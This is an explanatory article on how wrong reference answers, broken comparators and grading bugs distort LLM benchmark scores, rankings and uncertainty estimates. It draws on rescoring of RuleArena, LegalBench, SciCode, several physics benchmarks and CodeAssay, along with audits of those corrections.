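Wrong references can also change a ranking when m is 0 for every model, if the faults are concentrated in one subject. In this invented example, a physics benchmark has 500 questions about circuits and 500 about mechanics. A fifth of the circuit references are wrong and all the mechanics references are right:

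| Model | Circuits | Mechanics | Real overall accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 90.0% | 80.5% |
| B | 80% | 98% | 89.0% | 81.0% |

Model A is better overall, but it loses more credit because it is stronger in the subject with the faulty references. If the same 100 faults were spread evenly over both subjects, A would lead 81.0% to 80.1%. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that flawed questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, can favour some kinds of model over others if they are concentrated in certain fields or levels of difficulty.

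Reference answers may well be wrong more often on hard questions. Zhou and colleagues tested two other methods of rewriting competition problems, and the share of correct references fell from around 90% at the two easiest levels to about 75–80% at the two hardest. Strong models whose lead comes from hard questions would then lose part of it.

The RuleArena tax problems are a real example of uneven losses. On the 273 unaffected questions, Haiku 5.5 got 208 right and Gemma 4 31B got 195. On the 27 affected questions, Haiku's answers matched 16 of the corrected references and Gemma's matched 25. The missing zero had therefore hidden more of Gemma's correct answers than Haiku's, and correcting it narrowed Haiku's overall lead to 224 to 220.

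False acceptances can also distort rankings. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a test of AI agents in which the grading code sometimes checked the reference solution's database instead of the agent's. The bug came from how Chen's test software used the benchmark's code. The faulty grading passed about 94% of the failed attempts by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but only about 70% of those by Qwen3.8-Flash. Correcting the grades moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third of four, though its original lead was small enough to be due to chance.

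Wrong references also make it harder to distinguish a real lead from chance. If the models with accuracies of 95% and 90% make unrelated mistakes on sound questions, their gap on 1,000 sound questions is 4.3 times its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary between samples of questions. With 12.64% of the references wrong, the ratio falls to 2.5 if an analyst compares only the overall scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question instead. Both models fail the faulty questions, so those questions add nothing to the difference between them, and the ratio rises to 4.0.

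Correcting wrong reference answers often changes rankings less than scores. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in a sample of ImageNet-Hard, an image benchmark rather than a generated one. The old and new rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, so roughly 95% of model pairs stayed in the same order. But *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of tests in which a system identifies the meaning of a word in context, points out that a few percent of wrong labels can decide the order when the leading systems are within a point of each other.

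### False signs of memorisation

Wrong reference answers in a regenerated test can lower a model's score, and the drop can be mistaken for a sign of memorisation. If the original references are correct and a share e of the new ones are wrong, a model with true accuracy a on both tests scores e × a lower on the new one, even if it has memorised nothing.

Zhou and colleagues found that 4.86% of VarBench's reference answers for rewritten GSM8K questions were wrong. At that rate, a model with 90% accuracy would score 85.6%. At the 12.64% rate for competition mathematics, it would score 78.6%.

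Comparing several models can help separate this effect from memorisation. If m is 0 and the faults are spread evenly, wrong references multiply every model's original score by 1 − e, whereas memorisation should affect some models more than others.

When Qian and colleagues changed the numbers in GSM8K questions, GPT-4o kept 76% of its original score and Zephyr 7B kept 43%. If wrong reference answers were the only cause, they would have to make up 24% of the test for GPT-4o and 57% for Zephyr, but both models took the same test. An error rate of 4.86% would account for only about 4 of the 19.5 points that GPT-4o lost. Something else, such as memorisation or harder arithmetic, must have contributed.

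When Zhou and colleagues tested models on rewritten questions whose answers they had proved, many smaller models still did worse than on the originals. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1, 12.0 and 10.5 points at the three easiest levels of MATH. Some other models improved, often because the rewritten questions were clearer. The losses can't come from wrong references, but they don't prove memorisation, since a rewritten question may be harder than the original. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that the losses may partly reflect memorisation.

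Wrong references in the *original* test have the opposite effect on a model that has memorised them. Its m is close to 1 on that test, so it gets credit for repeating the mistakes. Another way to look for memorisation is therefore to check what a model answers when the published reference is wrong. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* did this with 211 human-made labels that it had changed. GPT-5.5 gained credit on 190 of them after the correction and lost it on 5, so it was not simply repeating the public labels.

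### All-or-nothing scoring

Wrong references do more damage when a question has several parts and a model must get all of them right. If each part has a 5% chance of a wrong reference, independently of the others, and m is 0, the chance that all k references are right is 0.95^k:

| Parts per problem | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 77% |

If a model correctly answers 90% of the parts with correct reference answers, and both its errors and those in the reference answers are independent across parts, the wrong reference answers lower its score on five-part problems from 59% to 46%.

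The faults within one script are rarely independent, though. If the winch script had a wrong formula for the motor's electrical power, the resistance would be wrong too, because the script uses the power to compute it. When faults cluster, fewer problems contain one. With 5% of the parts faulty in five-part problems, the ceiling is 95% if each affected problem has all five parts wrong and 75% if each has only one wrong.

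Problems in SymPyBench have one to four parts. Imani and colleagues report both Exact Match Accuracy, which requires every part to be right, and Partial Accuracy, which is the share of parts that are right. If one reference answer in a three-part problem is wrong, a perfect model loses credit for the whole problem under Exact Match Accuracy, but for only one part under Partial Accuracy. EngTrace's rule is in between, giving a response half credit if only some of its required values match.

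### Why more instances do not help

The formula for observed accuracy treats e as a share of questions, but in a generated benchmark the errors come in groups. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes errors in source datasets, including reasoning errors in GSM8K, that reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants.

If one of 150 equally weighted templates always returns a wrong answer, a perfect model loses 1/150 of its score, or 0.67 points, however many instances the builder draws. Extra instances only make the result look more precise. The usual standard error for a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score:

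| Instances per template | Questions | Observed score of a perfect model | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2,250 | 99.33% | 99.00% to 99.67% |
| 500 | 75,000 | 99.33% | 99.28% to 99.39% |

Neither interval includes the model's real accuracy, 100%, and the larger test gives a narrower interval around the wrong value.

The usual standard error formula assumes independent questions, which is a problem when questions come in related groups. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions from the same group and so increases when their scores rise and fall together. The clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, and three times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Gull and colleagues similarly treat the template, not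 the instance, as the unit of analysis when they calculate intervals for EngTrace.

In the example with one bad template, the clustered interval runs from 98.0% to 100.6%. It now includes 100%, but its upper end is impossible because the method uses an approximation that works poorly for scores this close to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally that such intervals can fail for small benchmarks, including ones with clustered questions.

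Clustering corrects the width of the interval but not its centre. If 15 of the 150 templates were bad, a perfect model would score 90% with a clustered interval of about 85% to 95%, which excludes its real accuracy of 100%. The calculation assumes the reference answers are correct and estimates how the score would vary with a different sample of templates. Adding templates doesn't solve the problem if the new ones are as error-prone as the old. With 1% of templates faulty, a perfect model loses one percentage point on average whether there are 150 templates or 1,500.

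### Consistency metrics

Imani and colleagues introduced three measures of how a model copes with variations of the same problem. A problem group contains versions of one problem that differ in their numbers, wording or format:

- The Consistency Score is the share of groups in which the model gets every variant right.
- The Complete Failure Rate is the share in which it gets every variant wrong.
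- The Confusion Rate is the share in which it gets around 40 to 60% of the variants right.

These measures are meant to describe the model, but faults in a script can produce the same patterns. Take a test with 50 groups of ten variants and a perfect model that never matches a wrong reference. If all the wrong references are in one group, the results are:

| Wrong references in the group | Accuracy | Consistency Score | Complete Failure Rate | Confusion Rate |
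|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99.8% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 99.0% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 10 of 10 | 98.0% | 98% | 2% | 0% |

One wrong reference in 500 lowers the model's accuracy by 0.2 points but its consistency by 2 points. A reference formula that fails for half the inputs makes the model look unsure of its method, which is how Imani and colleagues interpret a high Confusion Rate. A formula that always fails makes the model look unable to handle the topic.

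Scattered faults are worse for the Consistency Score. If each of the ten variants independently had a 5% chance of a wrong reference, the highest possible score would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, while the highest possible accuracy would still be 95%.

The effect of a bad template also depends on the number of groups. Although SymPyBench has 15,045 questions, its published percentages fit only 32 to 63 groups per model. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Consistency Score of 42.42%, Complete Failure Rate of 18.18% and Confusion Rate of 6.06% correspond to 14, 6 and 2 groups out of 33. With so few groups, one bad template could move a measure by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Sonnet leads the next most consistent model, Qwen2.5-72B, by 4.7 points, so two bad templates could account for the difference.

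Those two models' percentages also fit different totals, 33 groups for Sonnet and 53 for Qwen. If the models were scored on different groups, a faulty template could have lowered only one of the scores, and the condition that both models face the same share of wrong references would not hold.

Wrong numerical references could also create an apparent difference between question formats. Imani and colleagues report that Llama 4 Maverick chose the right formula in 95% of cases where it had failed the free-form version of the same problem. They attribute many free-form failures to the difficulty of writing a complete, well-formatted solution. That explanation is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if the answer key paired a correct formula with a wrong number.

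A group that every strong model fails completely is therefore a good place to look for a faulty script. In EngTrace, each model failed all 15 instances of at most five templates, so this check need not take long.

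## What happened to scores when benchmarks were corrected

There are two ways to measure how correcting a benchmark affects scores. The first, *fixed-output rescoring*, regrades models' existing answers after correcting only the reference answers or the comparator. Since the models' answers stay the same, any change in score comes from the correction.

The other way is to run the models again on the corrected benchmark. This is necessary when the correction changes a question, because the saved answers respond to the old wording. But the new score combines the effects of better grading, better questions and ordinary variation between runs.

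RuleArena has faults in both its reference answers and its questions. Restoring the missing zero in its tax script changes only the reference answers, so *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* could rescore the models' saved answers. Adding a lowest-cost rule to the airline problems would change the questions, so models would have to answer them again.

### Restoring one missing zero

Of the rescored benchmarks, RuleArena's tax problems, with their random taxpayer profiles and script-computed answers, are the closest to a template-based benchmark. Xiao and Cai identified the 27 wrong references before they had any model answers, so no model's performance influenced which references they changed. They then graded one saved answer per problem from each of three models:

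| Model | Accepted before (of 300) | Accepted after | Newly accepted | Newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 25 | 0 |

The scores rose by 5.0, 6.7 and 8.3 percentage points. Changing 27 references out of 300 can move a score by at most 9 points, so Gemma gained nearly as much as it could have. The order of the three models stayed the same.

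Of the 61 newly accepted answers, 48 explicitly set the negative line to zero, as the form requires, which suggests they didn't match the corrected reference by luck. The other 13 reached zero on that line without stating the rule.

The corrected scores are still slightly too low because Xiao and Cai did not fix a fault in the comparator. It takes its answer from the first sentence that gives an amount owed or overpaid, but that sentence may not be the conclusion. One Haiku response said early on that the total tax owed was $0, then correctly concluded that the taxpayer had overpaid by $16,387. The comparator used the $0 and rejected the response under both versions of the reference.

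### A comparator that rejected almost everything

Comparator faults can do far more damage than wrong references. On LegalBench's hand-written tax questions, the comparator deletes decimal points and rejects correct answers of zero. Xiao and Cai repaired the two faults in turn and regraded the same answers to the 96 test questions, without changing any reference:

| Model | Original comparator | Decimal points kept | Zero answers also accepted |
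|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 87 | 91 |
| GPT6 Luna | 9 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 84 | 88 |

The three models scored between 91 and 95% after the correction. Their original scores of 8 to 9% would have made the models look barely able to do the task. Luna went from first place to last, but the scores were too close both times for either ranking to mean much.

The size of the error depends on how a model writes its answers. The question asks for the amount first and doesn't forbid cents, and the first amount was a decimal in 76 to 82 of each model's 96 responses. A model that always wrote whole dollars would lose only the four questions with a reference answer of zero. Published LegalBench scores may therefore be much less distorted than these, but Xiao and Cai did not regrade earlier studies.

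The fault also makes the original comparator accept some wrong answers, such as $2,594.87 when the reference answer is $259,487. The repaired comparator rejected none of the model answers that the original had accepted, so this flaw didn't inflate the models' scores.

### Scores that fell

Corrections can also lower scores. The scoring program for ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents, ignores questions for which the model submitted no answer when it averages the scores. Deleting one of 285 perfect answers therefore leaves the score at 100%, but replacing it with a wrong answer lowers the score.

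Xiao and Cai counted missing answers as zero and rescored the same files. The scores are averages for matching the text of the reference answers, with partial credit:

| Model | Missing answers (of 285) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT6 Luna | 24 | 52.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 58.0% | 47.2% |

Gemma fell from first place to last on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words. It fell because the original average had left out almost a fifth of the questions, not because its answers had become worse.

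Most of the missing answers probably reflect formatting problems rather than weak reasoning, since they came from responses that failed Xiao and Cai's requirement to use JSON, a structured text format. A benchmark builder could also reject incomplete files instead of counting missing answers as zero. When Xiao and Cai rescored eight complete answer files from an earlier study, nothing changed.

### Wrong answers supplied as help

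A benchmark's wrong answers can also make a model perform worse. Some OpenExempt tasks give models the disputed limits for married couples as solved steps. To measure the effect, Xiao and Cai amended 69 problems to specify that both spouses file jointly, own everything equally and use the federal exemptions. They then asked how much property must remain unprotected.

Each model answered every problem three times: with the published amounts, with recalculated amounts, and with none.

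| Model | Published amounts | Recalculated amounts | No amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 of 69 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 of 69 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 of 69 | 64 | 69 |

All three models did best without any help. In one problem, a couple has a $54,990 car. Each spouse can protect $4,450 of a vehicle, and together they can apply another $30,850 to anything. The unprotected amount is 54,990 − 8,900 − 30,850 = $15,240. When Haiku was given the published figure of $4,450 as the combined limit for the car, it subtracted that instead of $8,900 and answered $19,690. It got the right answer in the other two versions.

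The correct answer was zero in 49 of the 69 problems, but the models also solved all 20 of the others when no amounts were supplied. The published amounts did the most harm where they could change the answer. Xiao and Cai had identified 19 problems in which treating those amounts as limits would do so, and 16 of Haiku's 19 failures were among them. Gemma's results are harder to interpret because recalculating the amounts corrected two of its answers but made three others wrong. Each model gave only one response per version, so differences this small may be chance.

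This experiment shows that rescoring can underestimate the effect of a wrong answer when a benchmark's questions also contain that answer. It doesn't provide corrected OpenExempt scores, because it required new responses and changed the legal task.

### Correcting SciCode

The largest correction of a benchmark with human-written questions and code-generated answers is *SciCode-Verified*. Hu and colleagues dropped one of the 65 test problems because its description did not determine a unique answer. In the other 64 they classified 262 defects by whether spotting them required scientific knowledge and by their effect on grading:

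| Kind of defect | Rejects correct answers | No clear effect on grading | Accepts wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 150 | 21 | 6 | 177 |
| Surface | 42 | 41 | 2 | 85 |
| Total | 192 | 62 | 8 | 262 |

The scientific defects include 77 unstated conventions, 33 wrong methods, signs or symmetries, and 14 tests that cannot distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Surface defects include missing text, broken cross-references and function descriptions that don't match the code. The 192 defects that cause correct answers to be rejected affect 155 of the 287 scored subproblems and 58 of the 64 main problems.

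Hu and colleagues then ran twelve models on both the original and corrected versions. Accuracy on subproblems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. Accuracy on main problems rose from 9–27% to 69–92%, with every model gaining between 53 and 70 points. A main problem counts as correct only if every subproblem is right, which magnifies the effect of each defect.

The rankings changed too. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro had the highest original score on main problems but came sixth on the corrected version. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from first to tenth on subproblems. Neither change is strong evidence about the models, because most scores come from a single run. Seed's original lead was one main problem, or 1.6 percentage points. On the corrected subproblems, fourth and tenth place are three points apart.

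GPT-5.5 solved 13 main problems on the original version of the benchmark, and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview solved 11. On the corrected version, they solved 58 and about 50. The original version had kept both scores low, which hid most of the difference between the models. The larger gap on the corrected version is better evidence that their abilities differ.

### Whether the questions became easier

Many of the repairs added information to a question, so scores might have risen because the problems became easier. Hu and colleagues argue that the repairs preserved the scientific difficulty. Their argument is convincing for repairs that state a convention, such as whether to apply the last reflection in a matrix factorisation, because the convention specifies which of two valid answers is expected without helping a model find either. The argument is less clear for a corrected formula or a restored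 constant, which can help a model with the calculation itself. Those repairs make a question easier than the broken version, but not necessarily easier than its author intended.

To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues graded the models' old programs with the corrected tests. The table gives the number of subproblems solved out of 287, with main problems out of 64 in brackets:

| Model | Original version | Old programs, corrected tests | New programs, corrected version |
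|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 160 (13) | 200 (25) | 273 (58) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 (11) | 196 (24) | 279 (56) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 (16) | 175 (20) | 265 (50) |
| GLM-5.2 | 144 (10) | 168 (19) | 242 (45) |

Better grading alone accounts for 20 to 35% of the rise in subproblem scores. This is probably an underestimate, because the repairs changed how 16 functions receive or return values, and some old programs failed only because of this change.

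The remaining 65 to 80% comes from the new wording and from running the models again. Random variation could raise or lower a score, so it is unlikely to explain why all four models solved 73 to 90 more subproblems. Most of that part of the gain must come from the information in the reworded questions. Hu and colleagues did not test how much of it came from resolving ambiguities and how much from making the science easier.

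SciCode normally supplies background notes by experts. Without them, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the corrected version falls from 95.1% to 82.6% on subproblems and from 90.6% to 65.6% on main problems. A model that scores 98% with the notes can therefore carry out a well-specified scientific calculation, but may not be able to work out the method alone.

### Physicists regrade six benchmarks

A larger group of experts reached a similar conclusion about physics questions, though none of these questions come from templates with oracle scripts. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty and graduate researchers review six benchmarks and sort apparent failures into benchmark errors (a faulty question or reference answer), grading errors (a correct answer that the comparator or judge rejected), and model errors (a real mistake).

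The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged over four attempts per question, except that the original CritPt score is an average of five attempts from the testing company Artificial Analysis:

| Benchmark | Questions, before → after | Score, before → after | Benchmark errors | Grading errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
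| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |

Of the 308 errors the experts identified, 194 were benchmark errors, 95 were grading errors and 19 were model errors. They recorded a benchmark error whenever a question was faulty, whatever the model had answered, so the model was not necessarily right in all of the other 289 cases.

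The scores rose for different reasons. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the main problem was rule-based grading. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The reference answer is √6P/18, and the model answered P/(3√6), which is equal. The comparator, which measures how many edits would turn one expression into the other, gave the answer no credit.

On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the rise comes almost entirely from removing questions. Multiplying each score by the number of questions gives an average of 95.5 questions solved by the model before the correction and 91.3 after it, while the number of questions fell by 86. Some of the removed questions were clearly wrong. One asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, neither of which can be negative, but its reference answer is −√2 instead of 2 − √2. A constraint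 test on the sign of the answer would have caught this error.

On CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, experts repaired 29 questions and removed only one. The grading method stayed the same, so the rise in scores comes from better questions and reference answers, and from variation between runs.

CritPt is the hardest case to interpret because its official reference answers are private. The reviewers worked out their own answers to 56 of the 70 challenges. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before repairs and 87.5% on the 54 that remained afterward. The repairs therefore explain only a small part of the rise from 32.3%. Even if the model had failed all 14 unreviewed challenges, it would have solved 66% of the full set.

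Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. Without the official answers, nobody outside the CritPt team can tell how much of it comes from wrong reference answers and how much from strict comparison, such as CritPt's default requirement that numbers agree to 12 significant digits. Only one expert reviewed each challenge, and the reviewers could use AI tools, so some of their answers may repeat a model's mistakes. GPT-5.6-Sol had tools in the new runs, but tools can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 17.7% to 54.6% without them. Ansari and colleagues also cite a separate Anthropic audit, in which the company's model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% after experts corrected 31 of the problem statements.

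In the full Humanity's Last Exam, which also covers other subjects, Zhai and colleagues confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and labelled 689 as uncertain. Models scored about 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version overall, and about 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or reference answer had changed. Answer keys written by experts without oracle scripts can therefore also contain enough errors to change scores substantially.

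### What reviewers miss when they check only failures

Reviewing only the answers that a benchmark rejected saves time, but it finds errors in just one direction. The true number of correct answers is:

accepted answers + false rejections − false acceptances

Someone who reads only rejected answers can find the false rejections but not the false acceptances, so the score can only go up.

In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of hand-written programming tasks and audited every task before releasing it. The auditor tried to write wrong programs that would pass the tests, and succeeded for 59 of the 138 tasks in the first batch. After the repairs, the researchers regraded 1,890 saved programs, of which 87 changed from fail to pass and 83 from pass to fail.

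These changes almost cancelled out, and overall accuracy went from 91.0% to 91.2%. Correcting only the 87 false rejections would have made it appear to rise to 95.6%. The models' individual scores changed much more than the average. Under the standard prompt, the gap between the best and worst models doubled from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

The comparison with the old tests is imperfect because the models wrote their programs from the corrected task descriptions. Some programs may have failed the old tests only because those tests matched the old descriptions.

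For four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues had experts review only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, which were 250 of 502. No one reviewed the other 252, so any wrong reference answers among them remain in the corrected sets.

On HLE-Physics, the model had already passed 104 of the 116 retained questions (89.7%) at least once. Suppose 10 of those passes were wrong answers accepted because the references were wrong. Removing those 10 questions would lower the share passed to 88.7%, while correcting their references and keeping them would lower it to 81.0%, because the model's answers would now count as wrong. The choice between removing and correcting bad questions can therefore affect the score more than the number of bad questions does.

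This bias doesn't account for the main result, because experts reviewed each selected question in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt regardless of the model's answer, and the corrected scores were still much higher. Wrong answers to open-ended physics questions also rarely match a wrong reference. Reviewing a random sample of accepted answers would be a more direct check. If experts reviewed 60 and found none wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all accepted answers were wrong.

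SciCode's auditors found 192 defects that reject correct answers and 8 that accept wrong ones, but this imbalance may also reflect what they looked for. They examined every problem, not only failures, but had little reason to suspect a defect when a program passed its tests. The *CodeAssay* auditor found many more weak tests by trying to get wrong programs past them. However, SciCode's tests compare precise numerical results, which are hard to match by accident.

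### Mistakes made by auditors

The code used to audit a benchmark can also be wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds of error from their own work on AI safety benchmarks. They made small changes to questions and tested whether a model's answers changed only when they should. They were not checking answer keys, but similar mistakes could occur when someone rescans or regrades a benchmark's answers.

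One type of edit changed the labels on multiple-choice options, but the scoring program built its questions from a different part of the data. On two benchmarks, the model therefore saw the same text before and after every such edit, which would have made it look perfectly stable. In another test, the scoring program could extract an answer from only 44% of responses and counted the rest as wrong.

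A third error reversed the meaning of a score. A test for social stereotypes pairs a more stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one, and the program marked the more stereotypical one as correct. A model scored 99%, which seemed to show excellent fairness but meant that it almost always chose the more stereotypical sentence.

Li and colleagues introduced one bug while repairing another. Their new program determined whether a model rated a statement as toxic by comparing the probabilities of two possible next words, but it checked only the 50 most likely words, which usually included neither. The program then gave the same default answer each time, so changes to the wording appeared to have no effect. The researchers noticed the bug only when they inspected the underlying probabilities. Their evidence comes from a single project with two models and five benchmarks, so it shows that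 such errors happen but not how often.

Human judgements are another source of error. In the physics review, two people independently labelled 196 of the rejected answers and disagreed on 56. Most disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grading, which doesn't affect whether the model made a mistake. But in 22 cases (11% of the 196), one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. A third reviewer settled all 56. The reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment by an AI system, which could have led two people to make the same mistake.

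Li and colleagues recommend publishing a log of every fault found during an audit, with its effect on the reported numbers, whether a repair introduced it, and a test that fails on the old code. Hu and colleagues keep a similar record for SciCode. Before each release, a program checks that every changed field has an entry and that every recorded change appears in the files, then reruns the reference solutions. Repairing a symmetry in problem 13 led them to redesign tests for six later subproblems. A second expert tried to refute each repair, but every reviewer was also an author of the corrected benchmark, and no outside group has checked their decisions blind.
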